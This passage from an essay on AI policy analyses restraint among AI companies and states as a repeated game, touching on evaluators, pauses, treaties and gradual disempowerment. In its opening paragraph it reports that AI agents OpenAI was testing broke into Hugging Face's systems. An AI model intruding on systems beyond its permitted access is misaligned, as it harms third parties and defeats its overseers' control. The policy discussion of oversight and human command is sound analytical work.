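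Accidents then made AI companies more willing to hold back. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic immediately committed to having the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this, according to the news agency ANI.

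Amodei's proposals fit the repeated game fairly well. Evaluators inside each company would raise q, the chance that cheating is detected, and a company can admit them without waiting for the others. Slowing down is a greater sacrifice, and Anthropic did not promise to do it alone. It released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after the essay appeared. Competition law may also be an obstacle, since regulators usually object when rivals agree to release better products more slowly.

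Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown, although his company had delayed a model over safety concerns. President Donald Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". On 29 September, he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

OpenAI's pauses show that a leading company can stop for a while and remain a leader. But OpenAI stopped because its own agents had become a danger to it, so the pauses are poor evidence that a company would give up a machine that works as intended. The pauses also concern how fast companies build better models. A company could follow every one of Amodei's proposals and still hand more of its decisions to the models it already has.

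### If restraint only buys time

A defender of the displacement argument can accept all of this and reply that restraint only delays displacement. Japan held out for two centuries and then gave in. If a bargain has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 50% chance of collapsing within about 34 years and an 87% chance within a century, and it is almost certain to collapse eventually.

This arithmetic assumes that the risk stays at 2%. If it instead halves every twenty years, as inspectors get better tools and governments get used to the arrangement, the chance that the bargain never collapses is about 55%. Nobody knows whether the risk would rise or fall. Rivals could learn to trust each other, but machines will probably also improve, which would raise the reward for cheating.

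The reply also assumes that a collapse is permanent. Poland can rejoin the landmine treaty, and people can take decisions back from machines. After the friendly-fire losses of 2003, the US Army's Patriot batteries in Iraq could fire only with the Air Force's permission. A government that hands command to a machine for the length of a war may be able to take it back in peacetime, as long as it has kept officers who know how to command, but under gradual disempowerment people lose this ability first.

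Even a temporary delay would be useful. Danzig observed that auditors, inspectors and courts developed slowly alongside the institutions they check, and extra decades would give people time to develop similar checks on machines. But a state that holds back alone risks falling further behind each year, as Japan did, and facing a worse shock when it can no longer hold back.

States could reduce that danger by building the machines and testing them in exercises, but keeping people in command unless a rival breaks the agreement. A state that cheated would gain little, because its rival could respond within days instead of years. In the game, this makes restraint easier to sustain. But each side would then have a machine ready to take over, and in a crisis each would have only days or hours to decide whether the other had already switched its machine on.
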